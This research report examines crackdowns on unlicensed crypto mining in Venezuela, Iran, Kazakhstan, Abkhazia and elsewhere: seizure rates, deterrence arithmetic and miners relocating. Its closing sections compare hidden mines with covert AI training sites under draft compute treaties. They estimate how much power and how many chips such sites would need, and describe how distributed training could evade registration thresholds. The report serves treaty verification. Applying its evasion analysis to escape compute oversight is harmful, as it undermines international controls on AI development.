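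### Venezuela invites miners in

Venezuelans were mining before the government took an interest. Caraota Digital's *Rafael Lacava anunció la confiscación de máquinas* reports that early farms operated in secret from 2014 to 2017, while hyperinflation and subsidised electricity made mining popular.

President Nicolás Maduro then made cryptocurrency a state project. In 2018 his government launched the petro, a digital coin promoted as an alternative to the collapsing national currency and a way around American sanctions. The government created all the petros itself, so nobody could mine them. But it encouraged people to mine other coins, and a ministry site in Caracas had a mining farm and school.

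A 2019 decree gave the cryptocurrency regulator, Sunacrip, the power to inspect miners, fine those who had not registered and confiscate their machines. Officials had already been taking machines without any rules for doing so, according to Noticia al Día's *En Gaceta* (2019).

In September 2020 Sunacrip issued rules for miners, which the law firm Baker McKenzie summarises. Miners needed a licence, had to keep records for ten years and had to join a National Digital Mining Pool run by Sunacrip. Anyone who mined outside the pool could be punished. Sunacrip also promised to encourage new mining farms.

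A compulsory pool would let a government see who was mining and how much, which Iran and Kazakhstan have had to estimate. But the rules don't show how many miners joined. The pool would also have handled all of a miner's income, so anyone who distrusted the state had a strong reason to stay out.

### The oil-payment scandal of 2023

In March 2023 the Venezuelan government ordered miners to stop. It had just begun investigating a scheme in which officials allegedly sold oil through Sunacrip and used cryptocurrency wallets to divert payments owed to the state oil company, PDVSA. Yapur and Itriago Acosta report in *With a Ban on Crypto Mining, Venezuela Is Killing an Industry* that police arrested about 80 people, including Joselit Ramírez, who had run Sunacrip. The oil minister, Tareck El Aissami, resigned, and police later arrested him too.

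It was never clear what miners had to do with this. Most of them mined Bitcoin, not petros. People familiar with the matter told Yapur and Itriago Acosta that the intelligence police were checking whether money from the oil scheme had paid for any mining equipment. By the third month of the suspension, no miner was known to have been detained or charged.

Mining groups estimated that 75,000 machines had been disconnected. If each drew 3.3 kW, that would have freed about 250 MW, but the government did not give freeing up power as its reason.

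The suspension probably hit registered miners hardest, because the state knew where they were. Alexis Lugo, who runs an educational cryptocurrency project, complained that miners had gone to great trouble to become legal and were now worse off. Unlock Blockchain reported that soldiers who stormed a gang-controlled prison that September found Bitcoin mining equipment, which was presumably unlicensed.

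The petro stopped trading in May 2023, and the government quietly ended it early the next year.

### Off the grid in 2024

Mining later resumed in some places. In May 2024 Venezuela's energy ministry announced that it would disconnect every mining farm from the national grid, this time citing the load they placed on it. The announcement came hours after a raid on a farm with more than 2,000 rigs in Aragua state, according to Knobloch in *Venezuela wants to disconnect all crypto mining farms from the power grid*. Rafael Lacava, governor of neighbouring Carabobo, said that farms there would close "because we need those megawatts".

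Knobloch suggests that the oil scandal may also have led to the 2024 crackdown. The scandal had weakened Sunacrip, the one agency with an interest in defending licensed miners. But overloading the local grid during power cuts is reason enough to disconnect a large farm, even without the scandal.

Some miners replied that mining was not illegal and that the ministry could not ban it, according to CriptoNoticias, a Spanish-language cryptocurrency news site. They also said it was unfair to blame them for the blackouts. When the housing minister later barred mining rigs from state-built homes, CriptoNoticias described this as a ban in practice, though not in law.

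### Who has enforced the ban since January 2026

The United States captured Maduro in January 2026, and Delcy Rodríguez became acting president. On 19 November, she signed a law to bring private investment into electricity generation, according to Diario Libre's *Delcy Rodríguez promulga la reforma de la ley del servicio eléctrico* (2026). Her government has moved closer to the United States and welcomed foreign investors but has kept the ban on mining.

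On 7 May 2026 the authorities reported that electricity demand had reached 15,579 MW, the highest in nine years. The same day, the electricity ministry confirmed an "absolute" ban on mining, according to 2001online's *Ahorro energético*. The minister, Rolando Alcalá, said that engineers from the state power company, Corpoelec, would inspect circuits in every state together with police and prosecutors, according to Ciudad MCY's *Minería digital está prohibida en Venezuela*. He attributed the high demand to economic growth and the weather, not to mining.

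Many of the people enforcing the ban are the same as under Maduro. Lacava was still governor of Carabobo, and in May he offered $1,000 for each verified tip that led to a working mine. His reward per mine is fifty times what Iran was offering per machine in 2024. The ruling party, the PSUV, has also helped. In August, a week after another record in electricity demand, its secretary general, Diosdado Cabello, repeated that mining was totally prohibited because of its heavy load and the low price of electricity, according to *PSUV despliega campaña de ahorro eléctrico y ratifica prohibición de minería cripto* (Hernandez, 2026). Residents in Aragua had reported several farms.

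In May, two years after the order to disconnect every farm, authorities in Aragua found one with more than 4,000 rigs, according to EFE's *Autoridades desmantelan una granja de minería digital clandestina*. A farm of that size draws about 13 MW. Corpoelec could hardly have missed it unless the farm had just opened or the grid was so badly metered that nobody could tell where the power went.

Andrés Velásquez, an opposition politician, says Corpoelec itself is involved. Infobae's *Denuncian que funcionarios chavistas montan granjas de minería* (2026) reports his claim that mines operate at the Macagua hydroelectric dam and a large substation in the state of Bolívar, and that the state's governor and the regional head of Corpoelec protect them. Infobae reports no documents or photographs to support the claim, which Velásquez made against political opponents just after the governor had publicised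 the seizure of 310 rigs at a metalworking company. Prosecutors could check the claim by visiting the two sites without warning Corpoelec.

The ministry may now find it easier to act against a mine, whether or not a court would accept that mining is illegal. In November 2026 the National Assembly approved articles that require customers to report large changes in their power use and give authorised staff access to their meters and supply points, according to Últimas Noticias' *Aprueban 95 artículos de la reforma parcial*. A hidden mine would usually break the reporting rule, even if its owner paid for all the electricity.

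### Did officials learn anything new?

In both countries, officials usually knew that mining was a problem long before they acted. In 2018, Chernomorenergo compared the load of 15 farms with that of a whole region. Abkhazia's government legalised mining anyway. After it banned mining again, it took more than two years to organise a serious search. Venezuela's government had licensed many of the miners it later disconnected.

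During crackdowns, officials did learn where individual mines were, in large part because they had started looking for them. Lacava's telephone complaints line led inspectors to a workshop with 13 rigs, and Abkhaz police found more than a thousand rigs in three weeks after the president told them to look. In all of 2024, the Abkhaz authorities identified 2,059, according to Caucasus Watch's *Separatist Abkhazia Strengthens Fight Against Cryptocurrency Mining*.

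But the problem grew in Abkhazia, so it would be unfair to conclude that officials there simply stopped ignoring it. Yearly electricity use rose from about 2 billion to 3 billion kWh between 2019 and the winter of 2023–24, and a government could reasonably accept a few dozen farms in one year and object to thousands of rigs in another. There is less evidence of growth in Venezuela, where the government gave other explanations for the record demand of 2026. It confirmed an existing ban on the day of the record, perhaps mainly to show that it was doing something about the power cuts.

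Venezuela's opposition and outside experts blame the power cuts on corruption and poor maintenance, while the government blames sanctions, the weather and sabotage. Miners are a convenient target for a government blamed for power cuts, because few voters will defend them and televised seizures of rigs are good publicity. Switching off the rigs does still free some power.

### Do governments act only when mining hurts them?

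Abkhazia in early 2023 fits this claim well. The government had tolerated a good deal of mining despite its own ban while Russia covered the electricity shortfall. When consumption exceeded Russia's limit and blackouts began, the president set up a headquarters within weeks. The shortage came before the bill, so the government was reacting to the blackouts at least as much as to the cost.

In March 2023, Venezuela stopped a mining industry that it had promoted and licensed, because of a scandal over oil payments in which no miner had been charged. The government may have feared that stolen oil money had gone into mining farms, or the arrests may have left nobody at Sunacrip with the authority to keep licences in force. Neither explanation has much to do with harm from mining, so Venezuela doesn't fit with the other cases.

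The claim is more useful in a weaker form: in these two countries, most campaigns against mining followed a power shortage. Both have had long electricity crises, so the pattern may not hold where power is plentiful. Counting political embarrassment as harm would save the stronger claim, but it would then predict nothing, because almost any crackdown can be explained by embarrassment.

A hidden AI training site would rarely cause such a shortage. At the strictest of the draft limits, it would draw about 130 kW. That is less than the 49 rigs that Abkhaz police found in a barn in March 2026, which used about 162 kW according to Caucasian Knot's *A mining farm was discovered in Abkhazia*. A government that searches only after blackouts would have no reason to look for a site that small.

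Even when mining does harm, a government may not act against the people causing most of it. Abkhazia had years of winter blackouts while its residents believed that the largest miners were safe from the authorities. Otar Khetsia, the head of Abkhazia's customs committee, told JAMnews, "We don't catch or prosecute murderers, so what can be said about miners?" He said that no law would work without the will to enforce it.

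## Seizing machines and following miners who move

When governments act against miners, they usually penalize them by seizing their machines. Whether this deters miners depends mostly on how likely a rig is to be seized and how quickly it earns back its price.

### What share of the rigs raids take

Iran made most of its seizures in 2021. The authorities had taken about 45,000 rigs by January of that year, according to CoinDesk's *Iran Reportedly Seizes 45K Bitcoin Mining Machines After Closure of Illegal Operations* (2021). They cracked down after blackouts that spring, and one raid on an abandoned factory near Tehran took roughly 7,000 machines, the largest haul until then, according to Lee's *Large-scale Illegal Cryptocurrency Mining Operation Raided in Tehran, Iran*. Later in 2021 Tavanir reported 216,758 machines from 5,380 farms, according to Forkast's *Iran closes down more unauthorized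 crypto mining farms*. That was nearly 172,000 more than in January, out of the 291,108 machines that Tavanir now claims for the whole campaign.

Tavanir later put the total number of machines seized at more than 250,000 by January 2023, 240,000 in February 2025 and over 250,000 that July. A running total can't fall, so Tavanir may have subtracted machines that went back to their owners, or different officials may have used different lists. Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown* says the 240,000 were seized in the past three years, which can't be right if most of them were taken in 2021.

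Seizures have picked up since then. Tavanir reported 12,500 machines seized over four months in 2026. The economic police reported 7,556 over four months to August, with 733 people detained and 721 court cases (Odoğlu, 2026, *İran polisi*). That is about ten machines per case. The two counts probably overlap.

Even the higher count is small compared with the number of rigs still running. If Iran has 500,000 active rigs and seizes 12,500 every four months, an average rig would go more than 13 years before being seized, and it would be obsolete long before then.

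The figure for Tehran province is smaller still. WANA's *Iran ranks fourth in global cryptocurrency mining* reports the seizure of 1,465 rigs from 104 farms there. That is 0.3% of the 427,000 rigs the same official estimated for the whole country. But the 2021 factory raid alone took almost five times as many rigs, so the provincial count must cover a shorter period or a smaller area than it appears to.

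Venezuelan authorities seized more than 2,300 Antminer S19J Pros in Maracay, the capital of Aragua state, in the raid that preceded the order to disconnect every mining farm, according to The Energy Mag's *Venezuela Cracks Down On Bitcoin Miners Amid Grid Concerns*. They seized about 11,000 machines in total in 2024, according to press reports. In the May 2026 raid, they found over 4,000 more in the same state, so the earlier seizures had evidently not deterred everyone.

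| Campaign | Rigs taken | Estimated total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, four months of 2026 | 12,500 | over 500,000 rigs | up to 2.5% |
| Kazakhstan, early 2022 | 67,000, or about 221 MW | 340 to 1,400 MW of grey mining | 16–65% |
| Abkhazia, 2024 | 2,059 | about 13,000 rigs | 16% |
| Venezuela, 2024 | about 11,000 | 75,000 rigs, the number disconnected in 2023 | 15% |

Kazakhstan probably seized the largest share, because its inspectors closed mines of several megawatts each. Its percentage is the least certain, since some of the seized machines may have belonged to registered companies. Malaysia's police have seized over 75,000 machines since 2022, but nobody has published an estimate of how many are running there.

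### What happened to the seized machines

Abdolmajid Eshtehadi, head of the Iranian state organisation that stores and sells confiscated property, said it held about 150,000 seized mining rigs and would have to release a large part of them because of court rulings. Some had already gone back to their owners, according to Financial Tribune's *Seized Cryptomining Equipment Released*. Gkritsi (2023) reported the same statement in January 2023. The stored machines were up to 60% of all the rigs Iran had seized by then.

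The courts' rulings went against the prosecutor-general's office, which had forbidden the release of seized machines until parliament passed a law on unlicensed miners. Almost four years later, on 2 December 2026, parliament approved an article that makes mining with unauthorised electricity, gas or fuel a crime and lets the state keep the equipment, according to Prime.

A miner who gets a confiscated rig back loses income only temporarily. Returning rigs also makes the seizure totals less reliable, because inspectors may seize the same rig again and count it twice.

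Eshtehadi wanted Tavanir to suggest uses for the remaining machines that would not harm the grid. Officials have destroyed other machines, and Iran International published a photograph of the authorities doing so in Alborz province.

Rigs are also easy to replace. Police found 123 smuggled rigs in a shop in Tehran's bazaar that claimed to sell electronics, according to ILNA's *فروش ماینرهای قاچاق در محدوده بازار تهران*. They valued the stock at over 6 billion tomans, or about 49 million per rig. That is around $560 at the July 2025 exchange rate, and less if the toman has weakened since.

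### When is it worth carrying on?

Suppose a miner makes a monthly profit P after paying for electricity, can expect to run for T months before a raid, and would lose machines worth V. Carrying on pays if

P × T > V

The miner has to expect to earn more before the raid than they will lose in it. V is the machines' resale value today, because the miner could instead stop mining and sell them.

Miners quote their income as the hashprice, the daily revenue from one petahash per second (a million billion guesses a second). CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* gives it as about $25.70 on 30 November 2026. An Antminer S19 makes 95 trillion guesses a second, so it earns $2.44 a day or $73 a month, well below the $6 a day in the earlier examples. A newer S21 makes about 200 trillion guesses a second and earns $154 a month.

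CryptoRank's *bitmain just slashed mining rig prices* lists December 2025 offers of about $4 per trillion guesses a second for one type of S19 mining machine and $7 to $8 for some types of S21. Traders Union's *Bitmain discounts S19 and S21 rigs amid market turmoil* also gives about $7 per trillion guesses a second for an S21. At those prices, an S19 is worth $380 and an S21 about $1,500. The offers were mostly for liquid-cooled versions, and hashprice has fallen since, so a used air-cooled rig may be cheaper.

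| Electricity price per kWh | S19: monthly profit | S19: months needed | S21: monthly profit | S21: months needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $73 | 5 | $154 | 10 |
| 2 cents | $26 | 15 | $104 | 14 |
| 5 cents | –$46 | never | $28 | 53 |

At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the S19 loses money even if it is never inspected. Hashrate Index's *Hashprice At All Time Lows* similarly calculates that air-cooled S19s would have to shut down at that electricity price if hashprice fell to $25. With free power, the same machine earns back its value in about five months.

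If TNB's figure for the average loss is right, Malaysian mines seem to run for ten or eleven months before they are stopped. That is twice as long as an S19 on stolen power needs to earn back its price, but only just long enough for an S21. The threat of seizure therefore gives thieves a reason to use old, cheap machines. In Iran, where a rig would run for 13 years on average before being seized, the threat hardly affects the choice between the two models.

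A small fine without confiscation is an even weaker deterrent, because the miner keeps the rig and the fine replaces V in the formula. An S19 owner with free power earns back a $100 fine in about six weeks and can then go on earning until the next inspection. Experts told IWPR in early 2021 that Abkhazia's fines were too small to deter miners and that confiscation might work better.

Large fines have a different weakness if the amount doesn't depend on the size of the mine. The $8,000 fine that Abkhazia later planned equals nine years' income from one S19. For a miner with 50 S19s, it comes to $160 per machine, or a little over two months' income. Confiscation doesn't have this problem, because that miner would lose all 50 machines.

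Under Iran's new article, a first offender would pay for the electricity used at the export tariff, a fine of two to four times that amount, and damages, according to IRIB's *استخراج غیرمجاز رمزارز؛ از جریمه چندبرابری تا حبس*. A repeat offender could go to prison. If the miner has no legal electricity connection, the court must assume at least a year's use. An S19 rig uses about 29,000 kWh in a year. At an assumed export tariff of 5 cents per kWh, the electricity and fine would total between $4,300 and $7,200 before damages, far more than the rig is worth.

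Even so, an S19 with free power would earn that much, plus its own value, in 64 to 104 months, and at the current rate of seizures it would run for an average of 160 months before being seized. It would wear out before then, but its monthly income of $73 would still exceed the expected monthly loss of $30 to $48. The expected loss rises if prosecutors can prove more than a year of mining, because the court then has to charge for the whole period. A miner who has run for three years would owe three times as much as for one year.

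The formula leaves out arrest, rent, repairs and the chance of a bribe. It also applies the same risk to every miner, although a large or noisy mine is easier to find, so a miner with one quiet rig has a longer T than average.

Changes in hashprice, the revenue a miner earns per unit of computing power, can affect unlicensed mining faster than raids do. Hashprice was $40.24 per petahash per second per day on 1 October 2026, according to *Bitcoin Kurs* (2026), and fell by more than a third in two months. That lowered the highest electricity price at which an S19 breaks even from 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour to 3.1. Worldwide hashrate in November was 8% lower than a year earlier, the first such fall since China's ban, according to Bloomberg's *Bitcoin Miners Hammered Again as Price Rout Squeezes Margins*. Miners who pay for their power switch off first, and their old machines are then worth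 most to people who don't pay for it.

### Moving to another building

A miner who expects a raid can also reduce the risk of being caught by leaving. The Star reports that miners in Malaysia move from empty shops to deserted houses. Akmal Nasrullah Mohd Nasir, the deputy minister, takes this mobility as proof that a syndicate runs the mines, but it is weak evidence because one person with a van could do the same.

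Twenty-five S19s, about as many as police find in an average Malaysian raid, together weigh under 400 kg. If they stand idle for three days during a move, their owner loses about $180 in income. The machines are worth $9,500, so if we ignore rent and the cost of a van, moving is worthwhile once the chance of a raid is more than about 2 percentage points higher at the old address than at the new one.

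Publicity, like a warning, can prompt miners to leave. Miners moved into ElementX Mall, a half-empty shopping centre overlooking the Strait of Malacca, in early 2022. The rigs were gone by early 2025, after a TikTok video of them spread widely. The Star did not report whether the mine was illegal.

### Moving to another region

Miners who move within a country are usually looking for power as well as safety. In November 2021 the Kazakh company Xive closed its farm in southern Kazakhstan. McGregor reports that its co-founder, Didar Bekbau, blamed electricity shortages and a grid that could not carry enough power from the north, where the coal plants are. Unlike a legal company, which can announce such a move, a grey miner would have to find a new power supplier without attracting attention.

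Some miners in China moved from places with plenty of power to places where nobody would look. Lee, the miner who split his machines among rural households, gave up the convenience of a large mining farm to avoid being found.

Iranian police catch some rigs on the road. They seized 26 vehicles carrying mining machines in the four months that Odoğlu covers. Iran International reported that in July 2025 power-company staff in Alborz stopped a vehicle carrying 26 rigs. If each vehicle the police seized had carried that many, those rigs would make up about 9% of all the rigs police seized in the four months.

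### China's ban and the move abroad

China hosted about 46% of the world's Bitcoin hashrate in April 2021, by Cambridge's estimate. The government called for a crackdown in May, and over the next few weeks one province after another closed its mines.

The effect was visible on the public blockchain. Bitcoin's hashrate fell by roughly half and returned to its old level around the end of 2021. Difficulty, which follows the hashrate with a delay of up to two weeks, fell by about 45% between mid-May and mid-July 2021 and passed its May peak in January 2022.

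These world totals are better evidence of how many Chinese miners stopped than Cambridge's map is, because they include rigs behind VPNs. If China had 46% of the hashrate and the world lost about that much, most Chinese rigs must have been off in early July. A minority may have kept running behind VPNs through the summer, especially if Cambridge had underestimated China's share to begin with.

Many then started again inside China. In Cambridge's data, the country had just over 20% of the world's mining capacity in September 2021. Mining difficulty was about three quarters of its old level, so 20% of the reduced total was about 15% of the total before the ban. On those figures, roughly a third of China's former capacity was running again within four months. This rebound is more plausible because miners could restart a rig at an old site or in a farmhouse within days, without building new farms.

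The other machines went abroad, were sold or stayed in storage. McGregor, using Cambridge's data, reports that Kazakhstan's share of world hashrate rose from 8.8% in June to 18.1% by the autumn. Part of that rise came from the fall in the world total. If a third of the world's hashrate had disappeared and Kazakhstan had gained no machines, its share would still have risen to about 13%.

Kazakhstan's electricity demand shows that a large number of machines did arrive. Deputy energy minister Murat Zhurebekov said in November 2021 that mining had raised demand on the national grid by 8% that year, compared with the usual growth of 1 to 2%. The extra 6 to 7 percentage points equal a constant load of 720 to 840 MW, or about 220,000 to 255,000 rigs. This is close to the 940 MW that the energy minister estimated for registered and grey miners together. Some of the machines were probably bought new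 rather than moved from elsewhere.

The United States gained even more than Kazakhstan. It had plenty of power and legal sites, but companies needed months to build and connect the sites, which is probably one reason the recovery took until winter. Manufacturers also kept shipping new machines, so fewer old machines restarted elsewhere than the recovery suggests.

CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin Mining Enters a New Reality* compares China's ban with the present slump in mining. Mining difficulty set a record in October 2025 that it had not reached again by mid-November 2026, when it was about 14% lower. Low prices have thus held mining back for longer than the ban did, but have reduced it by much less.

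### Leaving Kazakhstan and Abkhazia

Kazakhstan's power shortage began to drive miners out within months of their arrival. Bekbau said in November 2021 that some were going to Russia and the United States. The closures of early 2022 drove out others, including BigBlock, which moved to Siberia. The 55 owners who closed voluntarily could sell their machines or set them up abroad.

The average mine in that crackdown had about 1,600 rigs, which would weigh some 24 tonnes and fit on two lorries. Kazakhstan and Russia belong to the same customs union, so a lorry can cross from one to the other without the declarations that a shipment from China needs. Machines that left this way would be hard to count.

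Abkhazia's miners seem mainly to have moved their rigs from large farms into private homes. Owners who wanted to take their rigs abroad would in practice have to go through Russia, where electricity costs much more than in Abkhazia. For most owners, hiding a few rigs at home is probably cheaper and safer.

### Why moving is cheap, and what it exposes

Mining rigs are small and do not need a special building. A miner can sell them in one country and buy replacements in another, because every S19 does the same job. Unlike a training run, a mine can also move a few machines at a time while the rest keep working.

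Miners who move can't take their power supply with them. A house can run two or three rigs on its existing connection, and a shop somewhat more. A mine of several megawatts needs a new grid connection, so the largest miners depend on the power company's staff every time they move. Small miners can steal power at the new address within a day, but their load then appears suddenly. A utility with metered transformers could look for a constant load that disappears from one district and appears in another a few days later.

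Customs rules give authorities another way to act against unlicensed mining. Importers in Iran need a special permit from the industry ministry, and the national standards body has to approve the machines, according to Financial Tribune. Smugglers avoid this by bringing rigs in by boat and through unofficial crossings, bne IntelliNews reports. But a rig without papers is contraband wherever it goes, so the police in Tehran's bazaar could seize the 123 machines without showing that anybody had ever plugged them in. Kazakhstan's investigators also used customs rules, suspecting the 51 mines they closed of evading duties.

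Iran is now trying to make the resale market easier to watch. In late 2024 its communications ministry told large online retailers to remove advertisements for mining machines. The article that parliament approved in December 2026 would allow advertisements for selling, repairing or installing rigs only through a portal that the industry ministry supervises, according to IRIB. Anyone who advertised elsewhere could face prison or a fine and a ban on working in the trade for two to five years. Telecoms companies would also have to give the energy ministry data on unusual patterns of use. The data could help inspectors find a miner who had just moved, because a rig at a new address still has to connect to its mining pool.

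## How a hidden AI training site would differ from a hidden mine

Unlicensed miners have used enough electricity to train a very large AI model. If each H100 and its supporting equipment draws 1 to 1.5 kW, the 40 MW used for mining in Abkhazia could run about 27,000 to 40,000 H100s, and the 1,400 MW that Beklou estimated for Iran could run about 0.9 to 1.4 million. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) is the source of the upper figure. It estimates that 100,000 H100s, with servers and network switches, draw about 150 MW.

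These conversions show that loads of this size have existed without a licence, but not that anyone could get enough AI chips to use that much power. The world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI. Matching Iran's load would take 6 to 9% of that total.

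The unlicensed mining load was also spread across many sites. At 3.3 kW each, the 7,000 machines in the abandoned factory near Tehran would have drawn 23 MW, enough to power 15,000 to 23,000 H100s. The 25 rigs that Malaysian police find in an average raid draw about as much as 55 to 83 H100s.

### How large a training run the power would support

The size of a training run depends on four numbers:

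C = N × s × u × t

C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of chips, s is the peak speed of one chip, u is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, and t is the time in seconds. At 40% of the H100's peak of 989 trillion operations a second, 10,000 H100s running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) give

10,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

and 1,000 H100s give 3.4 × 10²⁴.

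*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024, and an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could therefore do about half of GPT-5's training computation in 100 days. It would draw 10 to 15 MW, as much as 3,000 to 4,500 mining rigs. The mining farm that authorities found in Aragua in May 2026 was that size.

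The table shows how long different numbers of chips would take to reach the limits in the four draft agreements, again at 40% of peak.

| H100s | Scher and colleagues, 10²⁴ FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues, 10²⁵ FLOP | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre, 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 27,000–40,000 (Abkhazia's 40 MW) | about 1 day | 7–11 days | 2–3 years |
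| 0.9–1.4 million (Iran's 1,400 MW) | under an hour | 5–8 hours | 3–5 weeks |

The earlier conversion of these limits into hardware implied shorter times because it assumed 8-bit arithmetic, which runs at 2.5 times the speed used here.

A site the size of a large mine could exceed either of the two stricter limits within a month. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days would take about 290,000 H100s drawing 290 to 440 MW, and no single mine in the five countries drew anywhere near that much power.

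Two of the drafts would ban some clusters for their speed alone, even if they had not finished any training. Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and Aguirre would ban those faster than 10²⁰, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Those are roughly the peak speeds of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Both drafts would also require a licence starting at a hundredth of the banned speed, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s. An inspector who found an unlicensed cluster would not have to prove what it had computed, just as Abkhaz police don't have to prove that a rig has earned any coins.

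### Why training is harder to scatter than mining

Lee, the Chinese miner, could put a few rigs in each farmhouse because the rigs work independently, but chips training an AI model have to exchange results. In the usual method, several copies of the model process different parts of the data. Each copy calculates how its numbers should change, the copies average these changes, and all of them start the next step from the same new version. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips update each other several times a second.

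A large model also doesn't fit into the memory of one chip, so chips hold different parts of it and pass intermediate results to each other for every batch of data. Servers in a data centre can exchange tens of gigabytes a second, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, more than a thousand times slower.

Epoch AI calculates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3 on chips in different homes. The model has 671 billion adjustable numbers and went through about 235,000 updates in training. If the chips exchanged every number at 32-bit precision after each update, one exchange would take about eight days and the whole run would take 5,000 years.

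Researchers have found ways to reduce communication between training sites. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their results. The sites can also compress what they send, for instance by leaving out the smallest changes. In early experiments with DiLoCo, sites could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance.

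But the loss grows with the number of copies. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing, and Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single data centre for the same result. A miner who splits 10,000 rigs among 10,000 houses gets as many coins as if the rigs were all in one place.

### Training over the internet in 2025 and 2026

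Large AI companies already divide training between data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would still be enormous, so this doesn't resemble what miners do.

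Small companies and volunteers have been training models over ordinary internet connections. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest of these training runs had used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest models, such as Grok 4. Their computing had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, mainly because small developers would struggle to gather enough chips.

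A later run came closer to what a hidden network would need. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion adjustable numbers at up to 20 sites at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. The sites repeatedly trained separately for 20 minutes, then exchanged results for 70 seconds, so they were computing about 94.5% of the time. Participants joined and left during the run, and at least 70 took part in total. The model did about as well as Meta's older Llama 2 70B on several standard tests and somewhat worse on others.

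0G Labs (2026), which sells a system for training over the internet, claims to have trained a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, in July 2025. But a model's parameter count doesn't show how much training it received, and the company was still retraining the model in public in March 2026.

By Rahman's figures, Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about half the strictest draft limit, and a seventieth of what 10,000 H100s could do in 100 days. It is also within the range Epoch AI had already given in December for training runs over the internet, so the new run was more an advance in method than in size.

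Scattering is less efficient with home computers. In July 2026 Avraham and colleagues reported that 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, had spent 40 days training Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion adjustable numbers. Per unit of computing power, the network processed data 63% as fast as a cluster of H100s in one place. The training data had 500 billion tokens (pieces of text), so a standard estimate of 6 operations per adjustable number per token puts the run at 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. About 19 H100s could have done that in the same 40 days.

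These projects were also public. Covenant-72B attracted participants by paying them through a blockchain for useful contributions, much as a mining pool pays its members. Someone running a forbidden project would have trouble recruiting strangers this way without also alerting inspectors. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that most systems for scattered training solve only one part of the problem.

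### MIRI's finding on small clusters

A well-funded organisation could avoid recruiting strangers by owning all the sites itself. In April 2026 MIRI reported that such an organisation could in principle exceed the training limit in MIRI's draft by using clusters too small to need registering. In response, MIRI added a limit on chip memory, which it estimates would nearly double the cost of such a scheme and force the evader to use five times as many sites.

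Rahman's full report followed in May. He concludes that scattered training could exceed "every existing or proposed compute threshold", though at a cost that rises steeply with the size of the run. His results do not fully support this, because the largest run he models is 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenth of the limit that both Aguirre and Miotti et al. propose.

The conclusion depends on a simulation whose main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and at most 16 billion parameters. Rahman extrapolated these estimates to models up to 300 times larger. He also assumes that the evader has plenty of training data and up to two years. He considers the general finding robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. Covenant-72B provides some support for his finding, because its training compressed exchanges much more than his simulation had originally assumed,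 with little loss of quality.

Rahman thinks evaders might fail. He recommends tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers, inspecting suspicious sites and tracing payments. Scattered training is less efficient, so it needs more chips, and a registry covering most chips would make those chips harder to collect. He expects little from capping internet speeds or watching internet traffic, because most traffic is encrypted and a determined developer could get around both measures.

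Cutting the internet briefly, as engineers did in Dagestan, would probably not expose a training site either. A training cluster in one building exchanges nearly all its data internally, so it could keep running during a cut. The sites that trained Covenant-72B needed the internet, but they worked for 20 minutes between exchanges, so a cut of a few minutes might not have changed their power use.

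### Repairs and the people who make them

If one of a hundred unattended mining rigs breaks, the owner loses 1% of the income until somebody replaces the rig. In an ordinary training run, all the chips have to finish a step before any can begin the next, so one broken chip can stop the rest.

Meta's Llama 3 run gives the best public figures on how often this happens. Teague and colleagues report that the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. That is about one interruption per 50,000 chip-hours. At the same rate, a site with 10,000 H100s would have about 480 interruptions in 100 days, or one every five hours. A site with 1,000 would have about 48, or one every two days.

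A training run can resume after some interruptions without a technician. According to Avraham and colleagues, data centres frequently save the model's state, keep spare servers ready and restart the run automatically. Somebody still has to fix the faulty equipment eventually. Common repairs include unplugging and reconnecting network parts and cleaning dust off optical fibres, and Teague and colleagues describe this work as hands-on.

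An operator might leave the site unstaffed and accept the losses. If every interruption permanently disabled one server with eight H100s, about a third of the servers would have failed after 100 days, or 19,200 chip-hours per server. The true share would be lower, because a restart fixes many faults. An operator with enough money could install spare equipment instead of employing technicians, but would then have to obtain more chips and hide a larger load.

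A Microsoft test that ended in 2020 suggests that neglect might do less harm than this. The company left 864 servers in a sealed capsule on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. This may be because the capsule contained dry nitrogen and nobody could bump into the equipment. But the servers had no AI chips, and Teague and colleagues point out that a less corrosive atmosphere would not prevent faults in the optical connections.

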